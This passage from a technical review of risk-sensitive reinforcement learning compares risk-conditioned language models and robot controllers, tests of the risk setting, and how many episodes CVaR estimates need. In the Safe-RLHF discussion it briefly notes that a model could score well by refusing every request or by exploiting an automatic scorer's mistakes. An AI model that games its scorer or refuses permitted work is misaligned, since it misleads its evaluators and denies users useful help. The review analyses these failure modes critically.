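A small *gating network* converts α into the mixing weights m₁ to m_K, which are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts the gating network and the K corrections (normally five). One version corrects the final layer, which produces a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. The other corrects the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different tokens.

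Both kinds of correction worked better than putting α in the prompt, and the attention version did slightly better than the final-layer one. On Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, the attention version added 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time per update, compared with 3% and 15% for the final-layer version. Liu and colleagues used the attention version for their main results.

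Another experiment varied K, the number of corrections. With a single correction, the mixing weight is always 1, so the model can't respond to α. On Safe-RLHF, a benchmark of prompts that can draw harmful answers, this version scored 7.34 at α = 0.2 and 8.68 at α = 0.8, compared with 8.54 and 9.19 for five corrections. Part of the difference may come from the extra trainable parameters, but going from 5 corrections to 16 improved the average by only 0.4%, and 32 made it slightly worse.

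### A guarantee between the training levels

Liu and colleagues proved that if a model scores within ε of the best possible at every training level, it scores within ε + 2Lh of the best possible at every level in between. Here neighbouring training levels are at most h apart, and L limits how fast scores can change with α. The bound comes from comparing the requested level with the nearest training level. The best possible score differs by at most Lh between the two levels, and so does the model's own score. At the training level, the model is at most ε below the best possible score.

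The proof assumes that all returns lie within a range of width R, and that the log-probability of any answer changes by at most L_π per unit of α. These assumptions give

L = (R + βL_π + RL_π/2) / α_min,

where α_min is the lowest risk level. In the experiments, α_min was 0.1 and h was 0.2. Even if L_π were zero, L would be 10R and 2Lh would be 4R. The bound therefore permits an error four times as large as the whole range of returns, so it guarantees nothing here. Reducing 2Lh to a tenth of the range would take a spacing of 0.005 or less, or about 160 training levels. The value of ε is also unknown, because the accompanying convergence proof shows only that training approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement, which need not be the best policy.

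In practice, interpolation worked much better than the bound guarantees. On Safe-RLHF, a model trained only at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 scored at most 0.05 lower at the held-out levels than a model trained at all five. A model trained only up to α = 0.5 scored 9.01 at α = 0.8, compared with 9.19 for the model trained at all five levels.

### One conditioned model against many fixed ones

The main experiment used Pythia-70M, five random seeds and the held-out risk levels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The model generated 64 answers to each test prompt, and its score was the average reward of the worst fraction α of those answers. On Safe-RLHF, the reward is the negative of a harm score from a separate model. On IMDB, the film-review task, it is a classifier's probability that the text is positive. On RealToxicityPrompts, it is the negative of a classifier's probability that the text is toxic. Higher scores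 are better in every column.

| Model | Safe-RLHF, 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, 0.8 | IMDB, 0.2 | IMDB, 0.8 | Toxicity, 0.2 | Toxicity, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 | −0.390 | −0.280 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
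| Logit mixing | 7.20 | 8.54 | 0.58 | 0.82 | −0.138 | −0.093 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

The conditioned model almost matched the models trained for each tested level. On Safe-RLHF, the differences of 0.04 and 0.02 are far smaller than the reported standard deviations of about 0.2. However, the fixed-level models were trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, which selects the worst answers across a batch, while the test evaluates the worst answers to each prompt. Fixed-level models trained with Liu and colleagues' own algorithm usually did better, and they slightly outperformed the conditioned model at the training levels. Sharing one network among all levels therefore seems to reduce performance slightly. In contrast, Choi and colleagues' conditioned robots had fewer collisions than their fixed-level ones.

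Logit mixing averages the next-token logits of the two fixed-level models on either side of the requested level. Liu and colleagues explain its poor results by showing that an answer unlikely under both models stays unlikely in the mixture. If one model gives a safe answer with probability 0.98, the other gives an unsafe one with probability 0.98, and both give a balanced answer with probability 0.01, an equal mixture gives the balanced answer a probability of only about 0.05. This may explain the results at 0.6 and 0.8, where the mixture scored below both of its component models on Safe-RLHF. At 0.2, it scored between them (8.48 and 7.01), so the more cautious model alone would have been better.

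Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia-2.8B, which has about forty times as many parameters, and, on Safe-RLHF only, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At α = 0.2 on Safe-RLHF, the conditioned Pythia model scored 8.61 and the one trained for that level scored 8.57. The corresponding Llama scores were 8.68 and 8.63. Conditioning added 25% to Pythia-2.8B's training time.

On Safe-RLHF, the untuned model, the prompted model and all five fixed-level models score exactly 0.05 higher at 2.8B than at 70M, at every held-out level. The difference is always 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts, so the pattern holds across 84 scores. The Llama scores for the same seven models are 0.11 to 0.13 above those at 70M. Scores from separate training runs on different networks should not differ by a constant, so the published scores may contain an error. Until someone explains or reproduces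 these results, the larger models add little independent evidence.

### How much the setting buys

On Safe-RLHF, an operator could use the model trained at α = 0.1 instead of the conditioned model. It scored at most 0.06 below the conditioned model at the four held-out levels, and it beat the model trained at 0.9 even when tested at 0.8. On RealToxicityPrompts, the model trained at 0.1 was never more than 0.003 behind the conditioned model. The difference on Safe-RLHF was larger when a language model judged the safety of the answers. At α = 0.2, the model trained at 0.1 won 41.5% of its comparisons with the conditioned model, while the model trained at 0.2 won 56.4%.

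Raising α changes the conditioned model's behaviour. When Liu and colleagues varied the α given to the model but always scored the worst fifth of answers, the Safe-RLHF score fell from 8.55 at α = 0.16 to 6.12 at α = 0.46. The benefit to the operator is less clear. In one published example, a user asks how to make poison to kill their boss. The model refuses at all four levels, but at α = 0.8 it adds that any attempt should take place under professional supervision, which makes the answer worse but no more useful.

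IMDB is the only benchmark where a less cautious setting appears to have a real benefit. At α = 0.8, the conditioned model scored 0.90 and the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79, with reported standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.25. If these measure variation across five seeds, the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.14 and could easily be chance. However, some of the standard deviations reported for IMDB are too large for that. The model trained at the tested level averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.24, but no score can exceed 1, so five scores with that average can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.21. The reported figures may include variation between prompts, in which case the uncertainty between training runs is unknown.

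The reward on Safe-RLHF also measures harm but not helpfulness, which is what an operator would hope to gain from less caution. A model could therefore score well by refusing every request. Each of the three benchmarks uses the same kind of automatic scorer in training and testing, so a model could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say human evaluation would be valuable.

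More fundamentally, the objective doesn't reward behaving differently at different risk levels. The best risk-neutral policy gives each answer a probability of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the formula for G gives β log Z(x) for every answer. Because this return is constant, its CVaR equals its mean at every α. Since CVaR can't exceed the mean, and no policy has a higher mean, this policy is optimal at every level. A sufficiently flexible, fully trained model could therefore ignore α. The differences in the experiments must come from limits on the networks and their training.

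The robot in the narrow passage can't control whether a pedestrian steps out, but in Liu and colleagues' setup all the randomness in an answer comes from the model's own choices, and the model can learn to stop making bad ones. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a related method that trains a model to write answers people prefer to an opponent's. Applying a risk measure to the model's own sampled answers changes the course of training but not the ideal policy for each prompt. Applying it to the opponent's answers or to differences between groups of people, which the model can't control, does change the ideal policy. The paper also reports better safety with no significant drop in how often people's predicted preferences favoured the model's answers, so caution may sometimes have very little downside.

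Caution is more likely to have a drawback when training also rewards helpfulness. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use separate models to score helpfulness and harm, and note that stronger training against harm can lead to refusals. Their method maximises helpfulness while pushing the quantiles of the harm distribution below those of a reference model. A designer can make the model more cautious by putting more weight on the worst quantiles. The degree of caution has a clearer purpose here than in Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, but the designer has to choose the weights before training.

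## Testing the setting before deployment

A risk-conditioned policy outputs an action for any α its operator enters, including levels at which it performs badly, as the boats did at α = 0.25. To find those levels before deployment, a tester runs the trained policy at several values of α, called *requested levels*, and scores each one by averaging the worst returns. The fraction of returns included in that average is the *evaluation level*.

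### Fix the evaluation level and vary the request

It seems natural to score each request at its own level, but that test can't detect a setting that does nothing. CVaR rises with α for any policy, because a larger fraction takes in better outcomes. The score of Liu and colleagues' single-correction model, which can't respond to α, rose in just this way. The first check is therefore to keep the evaluation level fixed and change only the request. Liu and colleagues did both tests on their full model, with these results on Safe-RLHF:

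| Requested level | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the worst fifth of answers | 8.42 | 8.55 | 8.48 | 7.85 | 7.12 | 6.12 |
| Score at the requested level | 7.77 | 8.16 | 8.56 | 8.60 | 8.67 | 8.74 |

The first row of scores shows that the setting works. The second row would look much the same if the setting didn't work. A policy that optimises its worst fifth should score best on its worst fifth, so scores in the first row should peak at a request of 0.2 and be lower on either side. The scores fit this, although the small drop at 0.12 could be noise. Liu and colleagues described the trend in this row as monotonic overall, rather than as a peak.

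For a robot, the tester should also plot average speed, closest distance to an obstacle and time to the goal against the requested risk level. Estimating these averages takes far fewer episodes than estimating a CVaR.

### Fill in the whole table

The second check repeats this at several evaluation levels. Suppose the robot in the narrow passage can also drive through slowly, with ten equally likely returns: one each of 10, 30 and 40, four of 45, and three of 50. A perfect risk-conditioned policy would drive boldly at α = 1, drive slowly at α = 0.5 and creep at α = 0.2.

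| Requested level | Evaluated at 1 | Evaluated at 0.5 | Evaluated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bold) | **46.5** | 23 | −15 |
| 0.5 (slow) | 41 | **34** | 20 |
| 0.2 (creeping) | 35 | 30 | **30** |

The tester compares scores within each column, where the criterion stays the same. The best score in a column should belong to the request that matches its criterion, as the bold figures do here. Neighbouring requests may tie if the same behaviour suits both. The table needs one batch of episodes per row, because the tester can sort a batch once and average any fraction of it.

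Choi and colleagues published only the mean rewards. With the narrow sensor, their resampled CVaR policy earned its highest mean reward at α = 1 (459), as it should, because CVaR at α = 1 is the mean. With the sparse sensor, however, it earned less at α = 1 (505) than at α = 0.5 (512), a difference of about two standard errors.

Liu and colleagues trained five models, each at a fixed level, and their results can be put in the same kind of table, with training levels in place of requested levels. On Safe-RLHF, the model trained at 0.1 did best on the worst 20% of answers, and the one trained at 0.3 did best on the worst 40%. But on the worst 60%, the model trained at 0.1 beat those trained at 0.5 and 0.7.

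Each row must also be internally consistent, and some published rows aren't. On IMDB, the model trained at 0.9 averaged 0.29 on the worst 13 of its 64 answers and 0.89 on the worst 52. The other 39 answers in that group of 52 would then have to average 1.09, but the score is a probability and can't exceed 1. At least one of those figures must be wrong, or the calculation differed from the published description.

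### Held-out levels, fixed-level policies and new conditions

A policy trained on a grid of levels needs testing between those levels, and also beyond them if an operator can enter such values. When Liu and colleagues trained a model only at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, it did slightly better than the full-grid model at 0.2 and 0.4, but worse at 0.6 and 0.8, which are above its training range. Choi and colleagues drew α from the whole range between 0 and 1, so no level was held out. Testing such a policy on unseen levels requires training a copy with a band left out, such as 0.4 to 0.6.

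Scores at neighbouring levels should also lie on a smooth curve. When Liu and colleagues scored each request at its own level, the Safe-RLHF score rose by 0.09 between levels 0.62 and 0.78, then by 1.44 between 0.78 and 0.86. The jump could be an error or a sudden change in behaviour, and somebody should explain it before an operator uses those levels.

The fourth check measures how much performance the policy loses by being adjustable. The tester trains fixed-level policies with the same algorithm, network size and number of steps as the conditioned policy, at least for the lowest, middle and highest levels in the planned range. The tester should run all of them on the same test layouts and starting positions, as Choi and colleagues did by fixing the random seeds. If the conditioned policy outperforms the fixed-level policy for α = 0.25, the fixed-level policy may have been badly trained,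 as may have happened in Choi and colleagues' comparison. It is fairer to compare the conditioned policy in each column with the best fixed-level policy, whatever level that policy was trained for.

The last check repeats the table under conditions that training didn't include, such as a heavier load, a slippery floor, slower reactions or missing sensor readings. A low α only re-weights events that happened in training, and Tang and colleagues' most cautious cars almost stopped merging in faster traffic. Choi and colleagues' office runs did not test slower reactions, because the real robot chose an action every 0.15 seconds, which is within the range of 0.12 to 0.16 seconds used in simulation.

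### How each failure shows

If the setting has no effect, the rows of the table agree to within sampling error. To find out why, the tester can give the policy the same situation at several values of α and compare the actions. If the actions are identical, the network isn't using α. If the actions differ but the returns don't, the task may have no trade-off between risk and average return, as with the language-model objective whose best policy is the same at every risk level.

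In a reversal at low α, the most cautious request scores worse in its own column of the table than a bolder request does. In the narrow passage, this would happen if the request for 0.2 scored 15 on the worst fifth while the request for 0.5 scored 20. Collision counts can also reveal a reversal, but the small rise in collisions that Choi and colleagues found from α = 0.5 to 0.25 with the narrow sensor was less than one standard error. If a reversal is real, the simplest remedy is to raise the lowest level an operator can enter.

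An agent that stops moving can pass every check on CVaR, because standing still may be the best policy for its reward function at the chosen risk level. Its CVaR is nearly the same at every evaluation level. For example, a robot that stood still throughout each of Choi and colleagues' 1,000-step episodes would collect −20 every time, so its CVaR would be −20 at every level. The tester therefore has to count finished, unfinished and crashed episodes separately, since a low collision rate means little if most episodes ran out of time.

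The realised tail can also differ from the one the critic predicts. Godbout and Durand use the term "CVaR evaluation gap" for an error of this kind in the recursion that tracks the remaining risk level. They also constructed a policy with no gap for the three-action task on which the recursion fails. It differs from the recursion's policy only in its action at low remaining risk and in its treatment of the boundary at 0.5, so a tester has to measure the gap for each policy. This takes several hundred episodes from the same starting state, scored with the same discounting as in training. For a method like RC-DSAC, whose critic includes a bonus for varied actions, the tester also has to add that bonus to the realised returns. The dangerous error is a prediction well above the realised CVaR.

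### How many episodes a tail needs

All of these checks depend on estimates of CVaR, which are noisy at low α. In *Variance of the CTE Estimator* (2005), Manistre and Hancock derived an approximate formula for the noise (CTE, conditional tail expectation, is the actuaries' name for CVaR). With n independent episodes, the variance of the estimate is about

(s² + (1 − α)m²) / (nα),

where s is the standard deviation of returns within the worst fraction α, and m is the distance from the α-quantile to the CVaR.

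The formula follows from a result that Hong, Hu and Liu (2014) give in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Let Y be the shortfall max(η − Z, 0), where η is the α-quantile of the return Z. For large n, the variance of the CVaR estimate is Var(Y)/(nα²). The shortfall is zero with probability 1 − α. Otherwise it has mean m and variance s², so

- E[Y] = αm and E[Y²] = α(s² + m²);
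- Var(Y) = α(s² + m²) − α²m² = α(s² + (1 − α)m²).

Dividing by nα² gives the formula.

Suppose a tester runs 500 episodes at α = 0.05, so that only 25 fall in the tail, and finds s = m = 20. The variance is (400 + 0.95 × 400)/25 = 31.2, and the standard error is about 5.6. Treating the 25 worst returns as an ordinary sample would give 20/√25 = 4, which is too small. Manistre and Hancock (2008) explained in *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"* that the second term is needed because the tester must also use the episodes to estimate where the tail begins.

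With a standard error of 5.6 for each setting, the difference between two independently tested settings has a standard error of 7.9. Differences below about 16 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error for one setting to 2 would take 3,900 episodes.

The formula assumes that the sample is large and that returns are spread smoothly around the quantile. A reward function that gives every crash the same penalty can violate the second assumption. Manistre and Hancock recommend verifying the formula for each application. In a simulator, this can be done by repeating the whole batch many times and measuring how much the estimates vary. They also note that the usual estimate slightly underestimates losses on average, though this bias is normally much smaller than the sampling error.

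*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of episodes needed. The tester makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and corrects for this by weighting each episode. If pedestrians normally block a doorway with probability 0.25 and the tester raises this to 0.5, an episode with a blocked doorway gets a weight of 0.5 and one with a clear doorway gets 1.5. Hong and colleagues describe the method as particularly attractive for rare events. It requires a simulator whose probabilities the tester knows and can change.

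### A bound without assumptions about the shape

A standard error is not a guarantee. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, restate a bound by Thomas and Learned-Miller that holds for any number of independent episodes and any return distribution with a known worst possible value. For returns, it works as follows. Choose an error probability δ of at most 0.5 and compute

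ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The next step is to move probability ε from the best observed returns to the worst possible return and compute the CVaR of this altered distribution. The true CVaR is no lower than this value with probability at least 1 − δ.

For 500 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is 0.055. At α = 0.05, the worst possible return then fills the entire tail, so the bound guarantees only that the CVaR is no lower than the worst possible return. The observed returns only begin to affect the bound at 600 episodes, and even with 5,000 the worst possible return makes up 35% of the tail. At α = 0.25, its share with 500 episodes is 22%. Under an older bound by Brown, which Pariente and Indelman also restate, the true CVaR at α = 0.05 could be worse than the estimate from 500 episodes by 90% of the range of returns. At α = 0.05, 500 episodes are therefore enough for a rough comparison of settings,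 but not for a guarantee about any of them.

### Why to repeat the training as well

Running more episodes improves the estimate for one network but doesn't show how a second network would behave after the same training with a different random seed. Such differences between networks may explain why the two published tests of the same boat produced such different results at α = 0.25.

Suppose the true CVaR varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10. In the example above, testing one network for 500 episodes estimates the method's average CVaR with a standard error of √(100 + 31.2), or about 11.5. Testing that network for unlimited episodes would only reduce the standard error to 10. Testing five networks for 100 episodes each takes the same total number of episodes and reduces it to about 7.2.

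Whether training runs or test episodes matter more depends on the decision. Showing that conditioned policies beat fixed-level ones requires several training runs of each. An operator installing one particular network needs to test that network over many episodes, and test again after any retraining. Someone who trains five networks and installs the best one should test it on new episodes, because its winning score is partly luck.

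### Choosing a level by hand

α does not set a permitted accident rate. At α = 0.05, the policy is meant to do as well as possible on its worst 5% of trips, but accidents may happen on 1% of trips or on 20%. According to Liu and colleagues, no field that uses CVaR has a generally accepted way to choose α. Practitioners follow a regulation or compare several values, and studies in the energy sector often use values between 0.01 and 0.1. Researchers have also estimated α from people's observed choices, which might eventually help to set it according to users' preferences.

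Without such a procedure, the most defensible approach is to set limits in ordinary units, such as the maximum collisions per trip and the minimum share of trips completed, before seeing any results. The tester then runs each candidate level on validation scenarios, keeps those that meet the limits by a clear margin, and picks the one with the best average performance. If the limit were 0.4 collisions per episode, Choi and colleagues' resampled CVaR policy with the sparse sensor would pass at α = 0.25 and 0.5 and fail at 0.75. The tester would choose 0.5, where the mean reward was 512, against 488 at 0.25. A level whose neighbours also pass is a safer choice, since a single good level between two bad ones is probably a fluke.

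The chosen level then needs a final test on new scenarios. If ten levels had the same true CVaR and each estimate had a standard error of 5.6, the level with the best estimate would appear about 8.6 better than it is.

### What the operator needs to know

Liu and colleagues recommend that, in high-stakes uses, designers restrict users to a validated range of α and log the levels users choose. The range is meaningful only alongside the test conditions, so a useful record of it might read: "α from 0.3 to 1, tested in steps of 0.1 and constant during each trip; 2,000 trips per level in 200 layouts; dry floors, loads up to 20 kg, pedestrians up to 1.5 metres per second; below 0.3 the robot often fails to enter doorways."

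The record should also identify the exact network and reward function, the number of training runs, and the CVaR, collision rate and completion rate at each level, with their standard errors. The control software can then reject values outside the range. Otherwise, an operator who wants extra caution could enter 0.05 and get a robot that blocks the corridor. Changing α during a trip requires separate tests, because trips at a constant level don't include the situations that follow a change.

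## Adapting the risk level online

The controller can change the risk level α during a trip, but it needs some measurement to base the change on. Researchers have used the controller's uncertainty, the robot's surroundings and the rewards the robot collects.

### Spread in the predicted returns

In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022) flew a 27.5-gram drone through clutter with only four laser range sensors, pointing forwards, backwards, left and right. Their method, ART-IQN, adds a rule for α to an implicit quantile network that they trained with a random α in each episode. At every step, the program takes the lower half of the N predicted return quantiles for the chosen action and computes their average squared distance from the median:

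V = (2/N) × the sum of (z_i − z_median)² over the lowest N/2 quantiles.

V is large when the bad outcomes are much worse than the typical one. After each step, the program subtracts η times the change in V from a weight w₁ and adds the same amount to a second weight w₂, with η = 0.5. It then sets

α = 0.1 + 0.9 × exp(w₁) / (exp(w₁) + exp(w₂)),

so α stays between 0.1 and 1 and falls when V rises. This rule does not aim at the CVaR of the whole trip, for which the remaining level would have to rise after bad luck.

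Because the changes add up over time, α depends on how far V has moved since takeoff. If a drone takes off in a cluttered corner, the value of V there becomes its baseline, unless the program counts the first reading as a rise from zero. The published algorithm does not specify which happens. The rule also depends on the scale of the rewards. A rise of 10 in V takes α from 0.99 to 0.11. That rise corresponds to a typical gap of only about 3 between the bad outcomes and the median, while the penalty for a collision is 25. Doubling every reward would leave the task unchanged but quadruple V, so the designer would have to retune η. V can also be low when a crash is likely. If every predicted outcome is a crash, the quantiles agree, so V is close to zero and α rises.

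The table gives simulation results from 100 layouts per column group.

| Controller | 6 obstacles: success (%) | Collisions (%) | Time (s) | 12 obstacles: success (%) | Collisions (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 74 | 15 | 12.5 | 59 | 17 | 18.5 |
| α = 0.25 | 72 | 17 | 10.2 | 67 | 25 | 13.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 73 | 19 | 8.5 | 66 | 28 | 9.5 |
| α = 0.75 | 69 | 22 | 8.6 | 62 | 31 | 8.6 |
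| α = 1 | 67 | 30 | 7.9 | 57 | 41 | 8.1 |
| ART-IQN | 77 | 17 | 8.3 | 70 | 15 | 11.8 |

ART-IQN succeeded in only three more layouts than the best fixed level in each case, which could be chance. Its combination of few collisions and moderate times is better evidence. With 12 obstacles, the only fixed level with a similar collision rate was α = 0.1, and it took 57% longer.

The real drone completed all 15 flights without a collision with ART-IQN and all 15 with a fixed α = 0.1, but ART-IQN took 15 to 20% less time. With the risk-neutral setting, the drone crashed on 5 of 15 flights. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon did not fly a moderate fixed level such as 0.5, so the flights don't show whether adapting α beats a well-chosen constant. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adaptive rules did little better than a fixed level. With six whirlpools and eight obstacles, the tail-variance rule made the PAIQN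 boat 13% slower than α = 1, raised its energy use by 15% and slightly lowered its success rate.

In a room with a U-shaped obstacle, the drone got stuck in the corner under every controller, including ART-IQN. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon suspected that such shapes were rare in training. Changing α only re-ranks the actions by their predicted returns, so it can't help if the network hasn't learned that backing out leads to the goal.

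### Unfamiliar states

V measures the spread that the network has learned to predict, so it may be small in states absent from the training data. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (ARA; Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) therefore bases α on novelty. ARA uses two extra networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's output on the states the agent visits. The second network's error u is small in familiar states and large in new ones. ARA divides u by its running average ū and sets α = exp(−u/ū). A state of average novelty gets α = 0.37, and one twice as novel gets 0.14.

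To show that no fixed risk level suits all conditions, Schubert and colleagues tested one set of learned values in a small grid world where wind can turn the agent towards lava. The best risk level α was 0.1 for one unfamiliar wind direction and 0.9 for another. However, they ran only 100 episodes per level. For the first direction, failure rates ranged from 22% to 33%, with a mean of 27%. Ten equally good levels would produce a range of about 20% to 34% by chance. The spread for the other direction is also about what chance would produce, so this experiment does not show that the best level depends on the wind.

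The results for simulated walking robots are stronger. Schubert and colleagues varied friction and body mass by up to 20% between episodes and trained five agents per method. On a four-legged robot, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than that of any fixed level, and on a one-legged hopper it roughly matched the best one. The best fixed level was 0.25 for the four-legged robot and 0.75 for the hopper, so a designer who did not know this in advance would have gained from ARA. On a two-legged walker crossing rough ground, ARA eventually failed a quarter as often as the risk-neutral agent and a seventh as often as a fixed-level agent, but its return was somewhat lower than with α fixed at 0.5 or 0.75.

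All these scores come from agents that used ARA while they were learning, so they don't show how well it would adjust a finished policy. *DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also adapts the response to missing knowledge during learning. At deployment, a designer would have to decide whether the novelty network keeps learning. If it doesn't, a new building stays unfamiliar and the robot stays cautious there indefinitely. If it does, the building becomes familiar through exposure alone, and α rises whether or not the robot has learned to move around it safely.

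The formula that converts novelty into α also matters. Schubert and colleagues tried α = 1 − u and α = 1 − u², and with either formula the four-legged robot hardly improved after 200,000 steps under changing dynamics. They attribute the exponential formula's advantage to its sensitivity to small values of u, but the linear formula falls just as fast near zero. A likelier reason is that both alternatives reach zero at u = 1, which leaves no usable risk level in any state more novel than average.

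Missing data is the central problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. Its estimates for actions that rarely appear in the records may be far too high, so offline methods usually lower those estimates or keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The strength of this correction is also a degree of caution, and a designer can make it an input to the policy, as with α. The operator can then set it after training, or the software can relax it as experience in use confirms the estimates. It should be separate from α because a robot may have excellent data about a gamble that often ends badly, or almost none about a harmless corridor.

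### Distance to obstacles

Lin and colleagues' rule for their boat lowers α as the nearest obstacle gets closer. With a sonar range of 10 metres, for example, such a rule could set α to the distance divided by 10, or to 1 when nothing is in range. This kind of rule needs no estimate of uncertainty, and an operator can easily predict what it will do.

The sonar could not detect the whirlpools, so the distance rule left α at 1 in open water with a strong current. The example formula would also lower α to 0.2 at a distance of 2 metres, and the same boat often failed when it ran a whole trip at 0.25. A few steps at a low α may do less harm than a whole trip, but they come when the boat has the least room for error.

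A risk level based on distance alone is also the same for a pedestrian walking away from the robot as for one walking towards it. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a network that sets a separate risk level for each obstacle. Their simulated wheeled robot had to cross a 12-metre square among 20 moving obstacles, which could suddenly swerve. At each step, the network outputs a desired speed and turning rate, along with a risk level and an extra safety margin for every obstacle. A safety layer then finds the permitted speed and turning rate closest to the desired ones.

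The layer decides what to permit using h, the squared distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle minus the square of their combined radii. It computes H, the rate of change of h plus a constant times h. As long as H is not negative, the robot closes in more slowly as the gap shrinks and never touches the obstacle. Because the obstacle's next movement is uncertain, H is random, and the layer requires its CVaR at level α to be at least zero. If H is normally distributed, its mean must be at least 0.80 standard deviations above zero at α = 0.5, and about 1.75 at α = 0.1. The level α applies to the next movement of one obstacle, not to the return of the whole trip.

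The risk levels for the three nearest obstacles must add up to 0.5. The network can therefore be more cautious about an approaching obstacle by accepting more risk from one that is moving away. Wang, Kim and colleagues tested what each adaptive part contributes:

| Risk levels | Safety margins | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Adaptive | 97.0 | 2.6 | 14.4 |
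| Fixed | Adaptive | 92.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Adaptive | Fixed | 85.4 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 84.8 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| No safety layer | – | 80.4 | 19.6 | 6.4 |

Adapting the risk levels raised the success rate by 5 percentage points when the margins were also adaptive, but by only 0.6 points when they were fixed, a difference too small to be meaningful over 500 episodes. Adapting the margins added 7 to 12 points. In a separate comparison, an older controller that adapts its risk level by a hand-written rule succeeded 52.0% of the time, slightly less than a similar controller with a fixed level (54.6%).

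The full method took more than twice as long as the version without a safety layer. With 30 obstacles, it succeeded on 88.2% of trips and took 16.3 seconds, compared with 42.4% and 5.9 seconds for an ordinary learned policy. These times cover only successful trips, so a controller that fails on the difficult ones looks faster than it is. The size of the delay is also uncertain, because the paper's main comparison gives a time of 6.9 seconds for the full method but the same 97.0% success rate as the table.

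Wang, Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of finishing without a collision. With a total risk of 0.5, the bound guarantees a probability of about 0.8 for each tenth of a second, which multiplies to almost zero over a 7-second trip. To guarantee the observed 97%, the bound in its simpler form would need a total risk of about 0.0004. The program also relaxes its constraints when no control can satisfy them, and the simulator gave it the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements. The evidence for DiffCVaR therefore comes from its success rate in simulation rather than from the guarantee.

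### Choosing by observed return

A robot can also try several levels of caution and keep the one that works best. Zeng and Dixit did this with their separately trained policies for a four-legged robot. They first tested the policies in simulation under eight conditions that differed from training, running 1,000 parallel simulations per network. PPO is the risk-neutral policy.

| Change | Details | Best policy |
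|---|---|---|
| Velocity readings | Slowly drifting error | α = 0.05 |
| Delay | Joint commands arrive 0.05 s late | α = 0.05 |
| Rough ground | Height differences up to 10 cm | Low α |
| Pushes | Random change of speed every 5 s | Low α |
| Friction | Random, between 0.3 and 0.7 | α = 0.25 |
| Old readings | Past observation used 60% of the time | α = 0.25 |
| Motor gain | Random, between 10 and 50 (22 to 27 in training) | PPO |
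| Slope | 20 degrees | PPO |

With drifting readings or delayed commands, the policy trained at α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR. Zeng and Dixit say that PPO did best in the two conditions closest to training. But all the training was on flat ground, and few people would have guessed that a 20-degree slope favours the least cautious policy, which is a good argument for choosing a policy by its results.

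They made the choice with a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the reward. Each trial runs one policy for a short time and records its return. The next trial uses the policy with the highest score

m + √(2vL/n) + 3RL/n, where L = ln(3Ke²/δ).

Here m and v are the mean and variance of that policy's returns so far, n is its number of trials, R is the range of possible returns, K is the number of policies, e is the number of the current trial and δ is a permitted error probability. The last two terms are an uncertainty bonus that shrinks each time the bandit tries the policy, so a policy with a few poor early results gets another trial.

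On the real robot, the bandit chose among α = 0.05, α = 0.25 and PPO. On grass, Zeng and Dixit hid soft 11-centimetre cones under artificial turf, and a run succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds. The last row for each surface shows how often the bandit picked each policy after 5,000 control steps, or about two minutes.

| Surface and measure | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
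|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: success (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Flat: reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Flat: bandit's choice (%) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ramp: success (%) | 55 | 70 | 30 |
| Ramp: reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Ramp: bandit's choice (%) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Grass: success (%) | 85 | 60 | 55 |
| Grass: seconds on its feet | 77.0 | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| Grass: reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
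| Grass: bandit's choice (%) | 0 | 53 | 47 |

On flat ground and on the ramp, the bandit settled on the policy with the highest reward. On grass it ruled out α = 0.05, the policy with the highest success rate, because that policy earned the least reward per second. The difference in success is uncertain. Zeng and Dixit report 15 runs per policy, but most of their percentages don't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 15. All of them would fit 20 runs, but even with 20, the gap between success rates of 85% and 60% is less than two standard errors.

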